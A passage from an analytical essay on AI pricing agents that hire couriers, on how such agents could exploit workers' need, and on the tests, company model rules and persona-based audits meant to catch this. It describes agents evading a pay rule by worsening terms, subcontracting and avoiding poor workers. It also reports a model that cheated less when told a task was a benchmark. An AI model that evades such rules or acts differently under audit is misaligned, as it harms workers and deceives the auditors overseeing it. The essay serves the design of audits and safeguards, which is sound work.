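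A short list of facts that the pricing program may use is safer than a list of forbidden facts, which will never be complete because other data can stand in for need.

The agent can also keep the wage the same and make the other terms worse. An extra hour of waiting and filming would cut the woman's pay, after bus fare, from $9.25 an hour to $6.17. An agent could single out workers who never refuse and add the hour only to their jobs, so the test has to count waiting time, proof requirements, deadlines and late payment as part of the terms.

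Subcontracting hides the wage. The agent could pay $25 to another company's delivery agent, which pays the courier $7, and the first agent's records would show only the $25. Tomašev and colleagues warn that harm can spread down such chains when each agent passes on requests without examining them. They count legal and ethical limits among the characteristics of a delegated task, so a firm could attach the pay rule to the job. Every agent in the chain would then have to accept the rule, and the first would have to get proof of what the courier received.

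Finally, the agent can avoid hiring poor people altogether. The extra protection for workers in need gives it a reason to. If a human must check every offer to such a worker, and each check costs $3, the firm makes $14.50 by hiring her and $17.50 by hiring somebody else. The pay test alone creates no such incentive, because under it the agent offers everyone $22.50, and people with poor alternatives are the most likely to accept.

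### Keeping poor people in the market

The simplest remedy for avoidance is to give everyone the same protection. If every worker gets the disclosures and the time to think, and reviewers check a random sample of all offers, hiring a poor worker costs no more than hiring anyone else. The trigger would then matter mainly for emergencies and requests for exceptions. Relying on it less is an advantage, because an agent will often misjudge who is in need, and looking for need means gathering the information that makes exploitation possible.

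The firm can also take the choice of worker away from the agent and hire qualified applicants in the order they applied, or by lottery. Hiring in order favours people who watch their phones all day, who may be the ones with the least other work, but unlike a lottery, it shuts out people who are caring for a child when the job appears.

An auditor could check whether people with few alternatives receive a share of job offers that matches their share of qualified applicants. This requires data about workers' need, so someone other than the firm should hold that data. Setting a target for the share of offers would discourage the agent more strongly from avoiding these workers, but the agent might meet the target by giving them the smallest jobs. The auditor would have to compare total earnings as well as the number of offers.

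None of this would be enough in lending, because a lender that must charge Carla the same fee as Bea has a reason to turn Carla down. A duty to lend to Carla would mean she could still borrow, but without a subsidy, other borrowers or the lender would pay for it.

A duty to deal makes most sense for essential services. A firm with one package to deliver can't hire everyone who needs work, and if it had to justify each refusal, it might use its own van instead of hiring anyone.

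### Formal methods

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned Kant's ban on treating people merely as means into a test that a computer can run. A designer lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goals of each action and the people involved, and marks each effect on a person as good or bad. On the reading closest to ordinary usage, the program applies these definitions:

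- An action treats a person as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects her and is necessary for one of the action's goals.
- An action treats her as an end if at least one of its goals is good for her and none is bad for her.
- An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

An action can fail the test even if it benefits everyone. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Both women gain, but the action is impermissible because Alice's happiness isn't also one of his goals. Most formal tests can't rule out an action that benefits everyone, which a theory of mutually beneficial exploitation must be able to do. Lindner and Bentzen add that someone who takes a taxi must have the driver's earnings among his goals.

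The test doesn't handle the wage in the errand case well. Hiring the woman affects her and gets the package delivered, so it treats her as a means. If delivery is the only goal, the test forbids hiring her at either $7 or $23. If the designer adds "she gets paid" to the goals, the test permits hiring her at either wage. The program records whether an effect is good or bad, but not how large it is. A designer could mark a $7 wage as bad for her, and the program would then forbid making it a goal. But $7 is bad only compared with a fair wage, and it is good compared with staying at home, so the designer has to choose the comparison before the program can run.

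The model also covers only effects that the agent knows about. That fits the first half of Ferguson's condition but leaves out culpable ignorance.

An agent can easily pass the basic test by avoiding people. Bob may let Alice drown, for example, because he doesn't use her for anything. So Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which says to choose, among permissible actions, one whose goals are good for the most people. This favours hiring someone over hiring nobody. But it counts people and ignores how much each gains, so it ranks paying two women $7 each above paying one woman $23, and hiring a well-off courier equal to hiring a poor one.

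Other researchers have tried to make agents consider how their actions affect what other people can do. One method, from reinforcement learning, adds part of other people's expected future gains to the agent's own reward. Let λ be the weight on the worker's gain. If the agent knows her reservation wage r, it maximizes

(v − w) + λ × (w − r)

Each extra dollar of pay changes this score by λ − 1. If λ is below 1, the agent pays her the minimum, $6, just as a selfish agent would. If λ is above 1, it pays as much as its instructions permit. No value of λ makes it settle on, say, $20.

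Some concern for the worker helps her only when the agent doesn't know exactly how poor her alternatives are. With λ at one half and reservation wages spread from $5 to $35, the agent's best single offer rises from $22.50 to $28.33, because more people accept a higher offer and each of them gains more. This is another reason to keep information about the worker's alternatives away from the pricing program.

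Methods of this kind seem better suited to protecting options people already have. A cartel makes customers' options worse, so an agent that gave those options enough weight would have a reason not to join. The $7 offer, however, adds an option without taking any away.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Much of what AI developers publish about their models' behaviour concerns the user. In the errand, the user is the firm, and the agent deals with the woman on the firm's behalf.

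OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's main rules on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. Two of them concern people other than the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Neither does much to protect the woman's wage. She gains a dollar from the errand, so a rule against harm may not apply, and an agent could attend to her circumstances in order to work out that she would accept $6.

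Some of the detailed changes matter more. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the new version, the model should not get around restrictions through delegation, which would cover the subcontracting trick if a restriction on pay existed. The model should also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. But users can now override the principle on controlling side effects. If the firm is the user, the people affected have no say in whether it does so. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

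OpenAI has a reason for not going further. It wrote in a March 2026 page, before the rewrite, that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable objection to a general duty of fairness, but it is weaker against a ban on setting pay by need, which is narrow and easy to state. A firm could also adopt the ban through its instructions to the agent, or a legislature could require it.

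Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The January 2026 version of the constitution addresses the woman's position more directly. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

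That would rule out inventing a rival courier who will do the errand for $6.50. It is less clear about an honest offer of $7. A considerate negotiator might think $7 is too low for someone with no other work, or that the woman can decide for herself. Claude has to use its judgment, and a firm that wants the same answer every time would have to add its own rule.

### An audit with matched personas

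The experiment outlined earlier, in which workers' messages differ only in what they reveal about need, can also test whether the agent follows the rule. The auditor sends the agent invented applicants with the same skills, distance from the pick-up point and writing style.

One pair of conversations proves little, because a language model may make different offers to identical applicants. If its offers to the same persona have a standard deviation of $4, the auditor would need about 250 conversations using each persona for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $1 between the personas, at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor can run that many conversations inexpensively by having software play the applicants.

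Some personas should also show need indirectly. One could live in a poorer district the same distance away, and another could have a history of accepting low offers within seconds. An agent that ignores a message about rent but pays these two less is using district or history as a proxy for need. The agent may still pay up to $4 less to a persona who is already travelling that way, because she doesn't need a $4 bus ticket.

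The auditor should record deadlines, proof requirements, waiting time and the number of follow-up messages along with the pay. The auditor should also record cases in which the agent makes no offer, because otherwise an agent could pass by turning away everybody who mentions rent. *Agentic Relationship Harm* guards against a similar problem by balancing requests from would-be manipulators with requests from people seeking help, so that refusing everything doesn't look like good behaviour. Detecting avoidance takes somewhat more data. To distinguish an offer rate of 50% from one of 40% with the same reliability, the auditor needs about 385 conversations with each persona.

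An agent might also pay the woman more because her rent is due. Strictly, this fails the test too, but an auditor has little reason to treat generosity as exploitation. A firm might still want to prevent it, since applicants would soon start claiming that their rent is due to get higher pay.

The personas shouldn't take work from real people, so they have to withdraw before the agent turns anybody else down. They also have to be convincing, because a pricing agent might behave better toward applicants it suspects are fake. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less on a task when told that the task was part of a benchmark. The auditor should therefore compare the results with the firm's records of real offers for similar errands. If real workers with few alternatives got less than the matching personas, the agent may have recognized the test.
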